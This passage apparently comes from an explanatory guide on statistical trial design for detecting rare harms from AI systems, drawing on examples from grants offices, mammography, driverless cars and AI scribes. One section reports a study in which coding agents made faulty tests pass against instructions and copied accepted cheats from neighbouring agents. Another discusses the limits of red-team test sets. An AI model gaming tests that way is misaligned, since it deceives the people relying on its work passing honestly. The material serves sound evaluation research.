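Reviewers also need a sample of cases that doesn't depend on complaints. Complaints are the easiest cases to collect, but AI can change how often people complain. Suppose each group has 10,000 applications, and the clerks wrongly refuse 50 grants without the assistant and 100 with it. Without the assistant, 40% of the wrongly refused applicants appeal. With it, only 15% do, because its letters are so polite and convincing. The office then receives 20 justified appeals from the comparison group and 15 from the assistant's group, so the assistant seems to reduce harm even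 though it doubled the number of wrong refusals. If reviewers instead rechecked a random half of all refusals in each group, they would find about 25 wrong refusals without the assistant and 50 with it. Complaints are still worth reading because they can reveal kinds of harm that nobody planned to measure.

Some of the people harmed may never use the system. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth randomly gave teachers in a chain of Turkish schools an AI tool for preparing lessons and measured the effect on their students. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* reports that the trial covered 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students over 10 weeks. Students whose teachers had the tool found their courses less enjoyable, interesting and important. The drop in motivation was modest, at 0.11 standard deviations, but asking teachers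 only how much time they had saved could not have revealed it. Teachers in the comparison group were free to use other AI tools, so the effect of using AI compared with using none could be larger.

In the same trial, the tool had no effect on average exam results, but students of teachers with a weaker record did worse. A system can help skilled users and harm the clients of unskilled ones, and the two effects may cancel out in the average. Trial teams should therefore decide in advance which groups to examine separately, such as beginners or people with little experience of AI, and recruit enough of them. Searching through many groups afterwards is unreliable. If the system has no effect on anyone, ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold still have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

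### When one number mixes trivial and grave events

Once a team has a list of harms, it is tempting to add them all up. A composite outcome counts a case if any one of several events happens. In the office, it might be "any error in the decision or the letter":

| Cases per 10,000 applications | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Only a minor slip, such as a misspelt name | 450 | 300 |
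| Wrongly refused grant | 50 | 100 |
| Any error | 500 | 400 |

The composite outcome shows errors falling by a fifth, and with this many applications, chance is unlikely to explain so large a fall. But minor slips are so common that they determine the result, so the office could announce a clear success even though twice as many people had wrongly lost a grant.

A composite can also make harm look worse than it is. The Polish study counted an examination as successful if the doctor found any adenoma or cancer, however small the growth. That rate fell, but the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after). Doctors found cancer in 6 examinations before and 8 after. The missed growths may therefore have been mostly the less dangerous ones. But advanced adenomas are rare enough that the data are also compatible with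 a fall of nearly half in their average number. The composite still matters, because doctors who find adenomas in more of their patients tend to prevent more cancer.

Researchers use composite outcomes because counting more events allows a smaller and cheaper trial. This is reasonable if the events are about equally serious and the system is likely to affect them all in the same direction. Otherwise, the most serious events need a separate outcome, and the team should report every part of the composite separately. The team could also weight each event, but this requires deciding how many misspelt names are as bad as one refused grant. The team should settle the weights before the trial, with help from people who apply for grants.

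Counting the grave events separately makes it harder to get a clear answer. With 1,000 applications in each group instead of 10,000, the office would expect about 5 wrong refusals without the assistant and 10 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

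## How many cases does it take to detect a rare harm?

Suppose the AI assistant in the grants office doubles wrong refusals from 5 to 10 per 1,000 applications. A trial with 1,000 applications in each group would have only about a 25% chance of detecting the increase. For an 80% chance, the office would need almost 4,700 applications in each group, and detecting rarer harms would take many more. The office can calculate these numbers before the trial with fairly simple algebra.

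### When nothing has gone wrong

The simplest calculation shows how high the true failure rate could still be after a system has handled n cases without a failure.

Let p be the probability of failure in any one case. The chance that one case goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent cases all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out a failure rate if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is therefore the solution of

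(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If a harm never occurs in n cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on its true rate is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. If the assistant handles 1,000 applications without leaking anyone's personal details, the true rate of leaks could still be as high as 3 per 1,000, or 36 leaks a year in an office that decides 12,000 applications a year. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence level, the office would need 30,000 applications without a leak. A single leak raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

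The rule assumes that the cases are independent, which is often untrue of AI systems. One fault can make the system mishandle every application of a certain type, so 1,000 similar applications reveal less than 1,000 varied ones.

### What a clean red-team test can exclude

Kaur (2026) applies the same arithmetic to adversarial tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 adversarial prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to any of them, its harm rate could still be as high as 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

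Kaur also calculated how often a model with a known rate of harmful answers would pass such a test by luck:

| True rate of harmful answers | Clean result on 520 prompts | On 2,100 prompts | On 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Sets of this size are adequate for detecting harms that occur once in 100 answers, but nearly useless for detecting harms that occur once in 10,000. If a million people each ask a model one question like those in the test set, that rate means 100 harmful answers.

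Kaur also compared the evidence from a clean result with the evidence from a single failure. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model's harm rate is 1 in 10,000 or half that. A clean result on 520 prompts hardly changes the odds, while one harmful answer almost doubles the odds of the higher rate. If the two possible rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, Kaur finds that a clean result is the stronger evidence. A rate of 1% would produce about five failures in 520 prompts, so a single failure is evidence for the lower rate, and a clean result is stronger evidence for it.

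These figures are a best case because they are calculated as if each prompt were an independent draw. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and Kaur counts 100 attacks by one expert, each building on the last, as a single trial. The test prompts also have to resemble real queries. Kaur compared two popular test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were much more similar to each other than to the queries. Without some reason to think that the test resembles real use, finding no harm in the test sets no upper limit on the harm rate among real users.

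### Comparing two groups

Clerks also send letters to the wrong address, so the office needs to know whether leaks are more common with the assistant than without it. The rule of three applies to only one group, so the office needs the formula for comparing two rates.

Let p₁ be the rate of harm without the system and p₂ the rate with it. If each group has n cases, the standard error of the difference between the two observed rates (its typical size of error due to chance) is the square root of [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n. For the result to be significant at the usual 5% level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. But the observed difference will often fall short of the true one. To clear the threshold 80% of the time, the true difference has to be a further 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.80 in all. Solving for n gives the number of cases needed in each group:

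n = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here α is the accepted risk of a false alarm, 5%, and β is the accepted risk of missing a real effect, 20%. The two z values are the 1.96 and 0.84 from above, and the square of their sum is about 7.85.

If a harm doubles from 1 to 2 per 1,000, the term in square brackets is 0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998, which is 0.002995. The squared difference is 0.001², or 0.000001. So n is 7.85 × 0.002995 / 0.000001, or about 23,500 in each group. An office with 1,000 applications a month would need nearly four years to collect both groups. If the harm doubles from 1 to 2 per 10,000, each group needs about 235,000 applications, and collecting both would take the same office 39 years.

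| Harm without the system | Harm with it | Cases in each group | Expected harms without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per 1,000 | 10 per 1,000 | 4,700 | 23 and 47 |
| 1 per 1,000 | 2 per 1,000 | 23,500 | 24 and 47 |
| 1 per 1,000 | 1.5 per 1,000 | 78,400 | 78 and 118 |
| 1 per 10,000 | 2 per 10,000 | 235,000 | 24 and 47 |

The last column shows that a trial needs about 70 harmful events across both groups to detect a doubling, however rare the harm is. Smaller effects take more events to detect, so a 50% increase requires over three times as many cases as a doubling. For 90% power instead of 80%, the office would need about a third more cases. It would also need more if it randomised whole teams or branches, because cases from the same team tend to be alike.

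### Reversing the burden of proof

Suppose a trial has 10,000 cases in each group and finds 10 serious harms without the system and 12 with it. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.5 to 2.8, so the system may have halved serious harm or nearly tripled it. The difference is far from statistically significant, but that doesn't justify the claim, which might appear in a press release, that the system "did not increase serious harm".

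In an ordinary trial, analysts assume that what is being tested makes no difference unless the data show otherwise. In drug trials, this protects patients from useless drugs, because the manufacturer has to show a benefit. In a trial that looks for harm, the same rule favors the AI system, because analysts keep assuming it is harmless unless the trial detects a harm, and the smaller and sloppier the trial, the less likely it is to do so.

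Before a non-inferiority trial begins, the team sets a margin, the largest worsening they would accept. The analysts then assume that the system is worse by at least this margin, and they drop the assumption only if the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin. A small trial has a wide interval and will usually fail this test, so a supplier who wants a favourable result has a reason to pay for a large trial.

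### The Swedish mammography trial

In Sweden's breast cancer screening programme, two radiologists normally read each X-ray. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to a version supported by AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each X-ray, and helped them find suspicious areas. Using only one radiologist for some X-rays saves work, but it might result in more cancers being missed.

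*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's primary outcome, interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed between a screening that did not detect them and the next one, or within two years if there is no next one. They are a good measure of harm because a missed tumour can be counted even if no radiologist notices the mistake. A count of cancers found at screening would be less convincing, since some of the extra cancers might never have made the woman ill.

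The margin was 20%. Without AI, there were 176 interval cancers per 100,000 women, so the margin allowed about 35 more. According to the trial's registration, reproduced in Veeva's *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)*, the team chose its rule for success by weighing interval cancers against radiologists' workload. That weighing is a value judgement, and someone who cares less about radiologists' time might have picked 10%.

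With AI, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so the trial met its target, but it would have missed a limit of 1.10.

An ordinary comparison of the same figures gives a p-value of 0.41, far from significant, so the trial does not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more interval cancers per 1,000 women, so screening a million women with AI could result in anywhere from 700 fewer to 280 more.

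A trial one-tenth the size that found the same two rates would have had about eight interval cancers with AI and nine without. An ordinary test would again have found no significant difference. But the confidence interval for the ratio would have run from about 0.35 to 2.25, extending past the margin, so the trial would have failed the non-inferiority test.

Even 106,000 women were not many for this purpose, because the trial had only about 175 interval cancers. If AI-supported and standard reading had been equally good, a trial of this size would have met the 20% margin only about one time in four. This trial met it because the observed rate of interval cancers was lower with AI, which may reflect a real benefit, good luck or some of each. A benefit is more plausible because screening with AI also detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference,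 and did not cause more false alarms.

### Driverless cars and very rare deaths

Some harms are too rare for any trial of ordinary size to detect. In 2013, human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least this safe. By the rule of three, they would have to travel 3 divided by 0.0000000109, or 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

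This is the easiest version of the question, because it assumes that nobody dies. Harder questions take much longer:

| What the miles are meant to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures, so the rate is at most the human rate | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
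| A rate 20% lower than humans', with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove driverless cars safe through test driving before releasing them. They were right about deaths, but companies have since released driverless cars and collected far more miles than a test fleet could.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes the largest set of figures. By the end of June 2026, its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares its crashes with police records of human drivers in the same areas:

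| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row amounts to about 3 crashes, where the human rate would have produced about 58. Chance cannot explain such a gap.

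The total is also close to RAND's 275 million miles, but it does not settle the question about deaths. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it does not yet have enough miles for a meaningful test. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. If driverless cars were twice as safe, they would likely have had one or two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Still, even if all three of the serious crashes had been fatal, a true rate much above 3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles would be hard to reconcile with the data.

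Researchers have been able to answer more detailed questions as the miles have accumulated. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that the comparison at 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury. At 56.7 million miles, researchers could split the crashes into eleven types and see that collisions at junctions had fallen most.

None of these comparisons is randomised. Waymo adjusts the human figures for where its cars drive but not for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. For injuries, it also raises the human rate to account for crashes that drivers never report. The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it shows how driverless taxis compare with today's traffic rather than with a sober driver in a new car. Waymo cites an insurance study over 25 million miles that partly addresses this, which found 90% fewer injury claims for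 its vehicles than for drivers of the newest cars. These problems could make the 82% reduction somewhat too high or too low, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, provides an outside check. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. In those years, companies had to report far smaller bumps than human drivers do, so the researchers read the reports and kept only crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. They counted 64 for Waymo's driverless cars. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rate as 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for humans. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's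 own analysis. However, both analyses rely on crash reports and mileage that Waymo supplied, so an error in those would affect both.

In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. Too few driverless miles had been driven there to show that the cars were more dangerous. Likewise, a small trial that finds no significant difference does not show that a system is safe. The institute could not calculate a rate for other companies. It counted 50 such crashes involving Cruise vehicles, but Cruise had not published its mileage.

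### Should small studies aim for power at all?

Some researchers think small studies of AI should not aim for statistical power. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) studied whether AI helps beginners do practical biology. This matters because the same help could reach someone who wants to make a weapon. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, they asked ten employees without laboratory experience to put a piece of DNA into harmless bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a protein. Five, chosen at random, could use OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, while the other five could use only the internet.

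Three of the five people with ChatGPT finished all the steps on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After those who had failed tried again, the totals were four and three. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small for statistically significant results, but they argue that formal tests make little sense for such studies because people differ so much in talent and motivation, and success is so hard to measure. They would rather record in detail how people use the AI and where they go wrong.

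Their own pilot shows why this is valuable. While they were developing the study, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. A count of successes and failures would not have revealed this error, and the researchers did not need a large sample to learn that it could happen.

But description needs enough people too. Suppose an AI gives dangerous advice to one user in 100. Among five users, there is only a 5% chance that an observer will see it even once. If none of the five has a problem, the problem could still affect up to 45% of users. (The exact formula gives this figure, since the rule of three works only for larger samples.)

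As a rule of thumb, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest putting at least 100 people in the AI group if a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure. The aim is to detect successes that happen about 1% of the time. But at that rate, a group of 100 has a 37% chance of producing no successes. The group needs 299 people for a 95% chance of at least one. Even then, one success would not show that the AI was responsible, since someone without it might also have succeeded.

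Variation among people is a reason to run a larger study rather than give up on statistical power. If ten people differ greatly in talent, their results may also be a poor guide to how everyone else would perform. When the effect is large, even a fairly small study can have enough power. If AI raised success on the first attempt from 20% to 60%, a trial with 20 to 30 people in each group would have about an 80% chance of detecting it. The study with five people in each group had about a one-in-seven chance. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that a larger study is more powerful, other things being equal, and recommend a few large experiments that several institutions might run together.

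A small study is therefore a good way to find out how a system fails and what a larger trial should count, but it cannot show that a failure is rare or that the system makes no difference.

Observers can also describe the cases behind a large count. For Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a journalist read reports of 78 driverless Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers, which crash rates alone could not have shown. Crash rates are still needed to judge whether 78 is many or few.

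### Getting more events from fewer cases

The ability to detect a rare harm depends more on the number of harmful events in a trial than on the number of cases, so a team can review far fewer cases by sampling where those events are common. Suppose one application in ten is complicated, and nearly all wrong refusals occur among these. If the overall rate of wrong refusals is 1 per 1,000, the rate among complicated applications is about 10 per 1,000. To detect a doubling of the rate, reviewers need to check about 2,300 complicated applications in each group, compared with 23,500 if they sample from all applications. Researchers call a sample chosen this way an enriched sample.

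Reviewing only complicated applications reduces the reviewers' work but not the length of the trial. If only one application in ten is complicated, the office still has to wait for about 23,000 applications per group to arrive, unless other offices contribute theirs. The result also applies only to complicated applications. If the assistant makes a new kind of mistake in simple ones, reviewers will miss it, so the office should also check a small random sample of those.

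Test cases can be even more concentrated. In an example from Kaur, a skilled attack succeeds 90% of the time against a model with a certain flaw and 10% of the time against a model without it. One failed attack is then as much evidence that the flaw is absent as about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary test prompts would be for a harm that occurs once in 1,000. These percentages are invented, and real testers would have to measure them by trying the attack on a model known to have the flaw. A manager in the grants office could apply the same idea by adding fictional applications with known traps and counting how many the clerks catch with and without the assistant. Neither method measures how often harm reaches real people.

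Counting near misses is another way to get more events. By RAND's figures, detecting a 20% reduction in deaths takes 11 billion miles of driving, but detecting the same reduction in reported crashes takes only 65 million. The office could count drafts that wrongly recommended refusal but that a clerk corrected in time. But clerks who trust the assistant too much will correct fewer drafts, so the number of recorded near misses could fall while more wrong refusals reach applicants. As with complaints, the office can address this by having independent reviewers check a random sample from both groups.

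Near misses also need a consistent definition and a known number of cases. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculated 1.67 incidents per million miles for self-driving cars, close to the rate of crashes that human drivers report to the police. But the incidents included near misses and software faults that no human driver would report. The incidents also came from several places, while the mileage covered only California. The rate is therefore weak evidence of whether the cars are safer than people.

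A near miss or a minor harm may also respond to the system differently from the serious harm it stands for. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. If deaths and minor injuries tend to happen in different kinds of crash, the overall fall in injuries could be a poor guide to the fall in deaths. A team that relies on an early sign should have evidence, preferably from earlier trials of similar systems, that changes in the sign have accompanied changes in the harm. Interval cancers are clearly linked to the harm that matters because they are cancers that screening did not catch in time.

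Finally, several organisations can pool their trials. A single office needs nearly four years to collect 47,000 applications, but twelve offices of the same size need four months. The offices have to agree before they start on which outcome to count and how to look for it. Each office should randomise its own cases, and the analysts should compare the groups within each office before combining the results. Otherwise, an office with many difficult cases and heavy AI use could make the system look harmful in the combined results even if it caused no harm.

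Pooling can also hide a problem in one place or one version. Waymo combines data from all its software releases, partly because splitting the miles would leave too few for each. If one faulty release drove 5% of the miles and crashed three times as often as the others, the overall crash rate would rise by only 10%.

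## Who should get the system first, and who should be compared with whom?

So far, the grants office has drawn lots for individual applications. It could instead draw lots for clerks or whole branches. The choice affects how many cases the trial needs and can determine whether a harm shows up.

### Cases, workers or sites

Randomising by case usually needs the fewest cases, because differences between clerks largely cancel out. But it fails when one case affects how the clerk handles the next. A clerk who has read a hundred refusal letters drafted by the assistant may start to write the same way without it, which makes the groups more alike, so the trial underestimates the effect. Clerks may also lose skill, as the Polish colonoscopy doctors perhaps did, and make more mistakes in the comparison cases.

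Randomising by worker reduces this problem, because each person either has the system for the whole trial or doesn't. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial of AI scribes, which record medical appointments and draft the doctor's notes. The trial randomly assigned 238 doctors to have Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a similar tool called Nabla, or no scribe for two months. Doctors with Nabla cut the time they spent writing notes by 9.5% compared with doctors who had no scribe (confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). For DAX, the cut was 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance. The doctors used the tools in only about a third of their visits, so these figures show the effect of having a scribe available rather than using it at every visit.

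The doctors also reported that the scribes "occasionally" made clinically significant mistakes. Notes that doctors write themselves contain mistakes too, and without a comparable report on those notes, we cannot tell whether the scribes made the notes worse.

Workers also talk to each other. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run studies of how AI affects human performance. The paper distinguishes contamination, where people in the comparison group use the system or a similar one, from spillover, where the system influences them indirectly, for example through a colleague's advice. Anyone can open a chatbot, whereas people in the control group of a drug trial, as one of the researchers pointed out, probably can't get hold of the drug.

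A trial team can block AI tools on the laptops it hands out, monitor AI use, or offer an amnesty at the end so that people admit to breaking the rules. Some of the researchers would then drop the rule-breakers' data. Because only the comparison group is barred from using AI, dropping that data could unbalance the groups, as the exclusions did in the fractions experiment. These measures also do little about spillover. A clerk who reuses a colleague's AI-written template breaks no rule and may not know where the template came from.

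Randomising by site keeps most of this sharing inside one group. It works badly when the sites are few and very different, or when people and cases move between them.

### When one participant affects another

Statisticians call it interference when one participant's treatment affects another's outcome. It can be very strong among AI agents, which often read and build on each other's work.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Vaid instructed them not to write code just to pass a test, and to report the problem if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass. In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents each. Over five rounds, each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the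 previous round. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest.

Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

The comparison of neighbours is not randomised, because after the first round the spread of cheating determined which agents had a cheating neighbour. Vaid's other experiments are stronger evidence of cause, since they changed only what an agent could see. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cheated 44% of the time when the team's record contained no cheat, and 96% of the time when it contained one that the system had accepted. But on a second problem, none of the agents in the networks cheated, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.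 A trial team therefore can't assume that interference in its own system will be as strong or as weak as in these experiments.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version of its agents cheats more than the old one. The new version starts cheating unprompted in 10% of tasks. Otherwise, both versions react to their neighbours as Vaid's agents did. If the company randomises single agents within a network, each agent has about three neighbours of the new version, and the chance that at least one of them cheats unprompted is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. The old agents then cheat in 0.27 × 44% + 0.73 × 2% of tasks, or about 13%. Following the cheating for one round gives these rates:

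| How the company assigns the versions | Old version cheats | New version cheats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each network gets the new version | 13% | 22% | 9 points |
| Whole networks get one version | 2% | 30% | 28 points |

The second row shows what would happen if the company switched entirely to the new agents. The trial that randomises within networks finds only a third of that harm, because the new agents have spread cheating to the comparison group. Randomising whole networks avoids this underestimate.

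Interference can hide benefits too. When the honest agents in Vaid's networks posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached 12% instead of 30%. If a safer version warned its neighbours, it would also protect the comparison group, and the trial would underestimate its benefit.

For this to work, most contact between participants has to happen within groups. Vaid points out that a code repository, a team record or a shared memory can carry a cheat to every agent that uses it. Two teams of agents that write to the same repository therefore belong in the same group, even if they work for different departments.

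### The price of randomising groups

Vaid also compared two ways of linking the agents. Cheating reached 34% of agents in one kind of network and 26% in the other. The experiment had little power to show whether this difference was real, because its more than 3,000 agents were spread across only 12 networks.

A cluster is a group that researchers randomise as a whole. Cases from one cluster tend to be alike. For example, applications to the same branch come from the same area, and the same manager trained the clerks who decide them. The intracluster correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if two cases from one branch are no more alike than two from different branches, and 1 if all the cases in a branch turn out the same.

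Suppose a branch has m cases, each with variance σ². The variance of their sum consists of m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the branch's average:

(σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the cases were independent, the variance would be σ²/m. The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which a trial has to multiply its sample size because it randomises clusters.

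If ρ is 0.01, which sounds negligible, the design effect for branches with 1,000 applications each is 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11. Dividing the number of applications by the design effect shows how many independent ones they are worth:

| Branches in each group | Applications per branch | Applications in each group | Design effect | Worth in independent applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10.99 | 910 |
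| 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 20.99 | 953 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 10.99 | 1,820 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1.99 | 5,025 |

Doubling the number of branches doubles the information, but doubling the applications per branch adds almost none. With k branches, the last column cannot exceed k/ρ, so ten branches provide no more information than 1,000 independent applications, however long the trial lasts. To detect a rise in wrong refusals from 5 to 10 per 1,000, the office needs 4,700 independent applications in each group, which at this ρ requires at least 47 branches per group.

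The result depends heavily on ρ. If ρ is 0.001, ten branches with 1,000 applications each give about as much information as 5,000 independent applications, which is enough. The office should therefore estimate ρ from old records before it decides how many branches to recruit. With only one branch in each group, no number of applications would be enough, because any difference between the groups could be due to the branches rather than the system.

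### A rollout in random order

Few organisations can install a system everywhere on the same day. In a stepped-wedge trial, every cluster starts without the system and eventually gets it, in random order. Some researchers call this a phased implementation trial, according to the review *Stepped wedge randomised controlled trials*.

Suppose four branches get the assistant one after another. Without it, 6% of decisions would be wrong in the first period, and the rate would fall by half a percentage point each period because of a new training programme. The assistant does harm: it adds half a point. Leaving out chance, the error rates are:

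| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch A | 6.0% | 6.0% (AI) | 5.5% (AI) | 5.0% (AI) | 4.5% (AI) |
| Branch B | 6.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% (AI) | 5.0% (AI) | 4.5% (AI) |
| Branch C | 6.0% | 5.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% (AI) | 4.5% (AI) |
| Branch D | 6.0% | 5.5% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 4.5% (AI) |

A simple before-and-after comparison makes the assistant seem to prevent errors, because the ten results without it average 5.5% and the ten with it average 5.0%. But most of the results with the assistant come from later periods, when the training programme had already reduced errors. Within periods 2, 3 and 4, the error rate is always half a percentage point higher in branches with the assistant than in those still waiting for it.

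The standard model, which Hussey and Hughes (2007) introduced, separates these influences:

outcome = cluster effect + period effect + treatment effect + chance

In symbols, for cluster k in period t,

Yₖₜ = αₖ + βₜ + θXₖₜ + εₖₜ

Here αₖ is the usual level of cluster k, βₜ is the effect of period t on every cluster, and Xₖₜ is 1 if cluster k has the system in period t and 0 if not. The treatment effect is θ, which is correctly estimated as half a point in the example.

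The statistical model uses two kinds of comparison, which *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* calls vertical and horizontal. Vertical comparisons are between clusters with the system and clusters without it in the same period, so they keep the benefit of randomisation. Horizontal comparisons are between each cluster and its own past. They help when clusters differ a lot, but they work only if the model accounts correctly for change over time.

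For this reason, Hemming and Taljaard (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, consider a stepped-wedge trial at greater risk of bias than an ordinary cluster trial, especially when it has a few, widely differing clusters. If a new benefit rule increased errors in branch A but not in the others, a single period effect for all four branches could not describe the change. Some analysts have not adjusted for period at all. Hemming, Taljaard and Forbes (2017), in *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples*, count this among the major shortcomings of published trials, and the review *Analysis and reporting of stepped wedge randomised controlled trials* found one such case among ten.

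### The Wisconsin trial of an AI scribe

Most evidence on AI scribes comes from studies with weaker designs. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025) surveyed clinicians in six American health systems before they got a scribe and again after 30 days. Burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%, according to HealthDay's *Ambient artificial intelligence scribe linked to reduction in burnout*, but the study had no comparison group.

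The University of Wisconsin's health system, UW Health, ran a stepped-wedge trial instead. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) explains that UW Health couldn't give the scribe, made by Abridge, to everyone at once and wanted all participants to get it eventually.

Before the trial, 20 clinicians used the scribe in 8,527 appointments over about three and a half months. During this preparatory phase, professional coders checked the notes against the diagnoses recorded for each visit and found that accuracy had dropped from 79% to 35%. To make room for the AI's text, UW Health had simplified its note template and removed an automatic list of the patient's diagnoses. A new template and more training brought accuracy back to 80%.

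UW Health also had an automatic system to detect sudden changes in how much clinicians used the scribe, how long they spent on notes and how much they worked after hours. In the weeks around the template change, none of these measures changed by more than chance could explain. The coders found the problem by reading the notes. They spent almost 600 hours reading, so for the trial the team built a checker based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but it found only about two-thirds of the diagnoses it should have.

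The trial began in October 2024 and lasted 24 weeks. It randomised 66 clinicians individually, so each clinician formed a cluster of repeated measurements. One wave got the scribe in week 1, another in week 7 and the last in week 13 (Rethinking Clinical Trials, *New Podcast Episode Considers Impact of New Digital Technologies*, 2026).

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) measured two primary outcomes, burnout and professional fulfilment, on five-point survey scales. Because there were two, each had to meet a significance threshold of 0.025 instead of 0.05. According to the review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, burnout fell by 0.44 points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Fulfilment rose by 0.14 points with a p-value of 0.04, so it missed the threshold.

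Clinicians also spent about 21 minutes less per day on notes, a result that held up when Afshar and Baumann removed a few extreme values that seemed to be errors. The saving in after-hours work was initially about 30 minutes, but without the most extreme 3% of values it shrank to about 11 minutes, with a confidence interval that reached zero. UW Health's chief medical information officer says in *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* that such a trial provides "indisputable data", which is fair for burnout but too strong for after-hours work.

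The trial could have detected harm to clinicians, such as longer or more exhausting days from correcting bad drafts. Since 99.7% of the surveys came back, few unhappy users could have been missed. The trial could also have detected a large drop in the quality of diagnosis codes. In a sample of 6,110 notes, half of them written with the scribe, the codes matched the notes better when the scribe was used (6.87 against 5.94 out of 10). But clinicians could choose when to use the scribe, so simpler visits might explain part of the difference.

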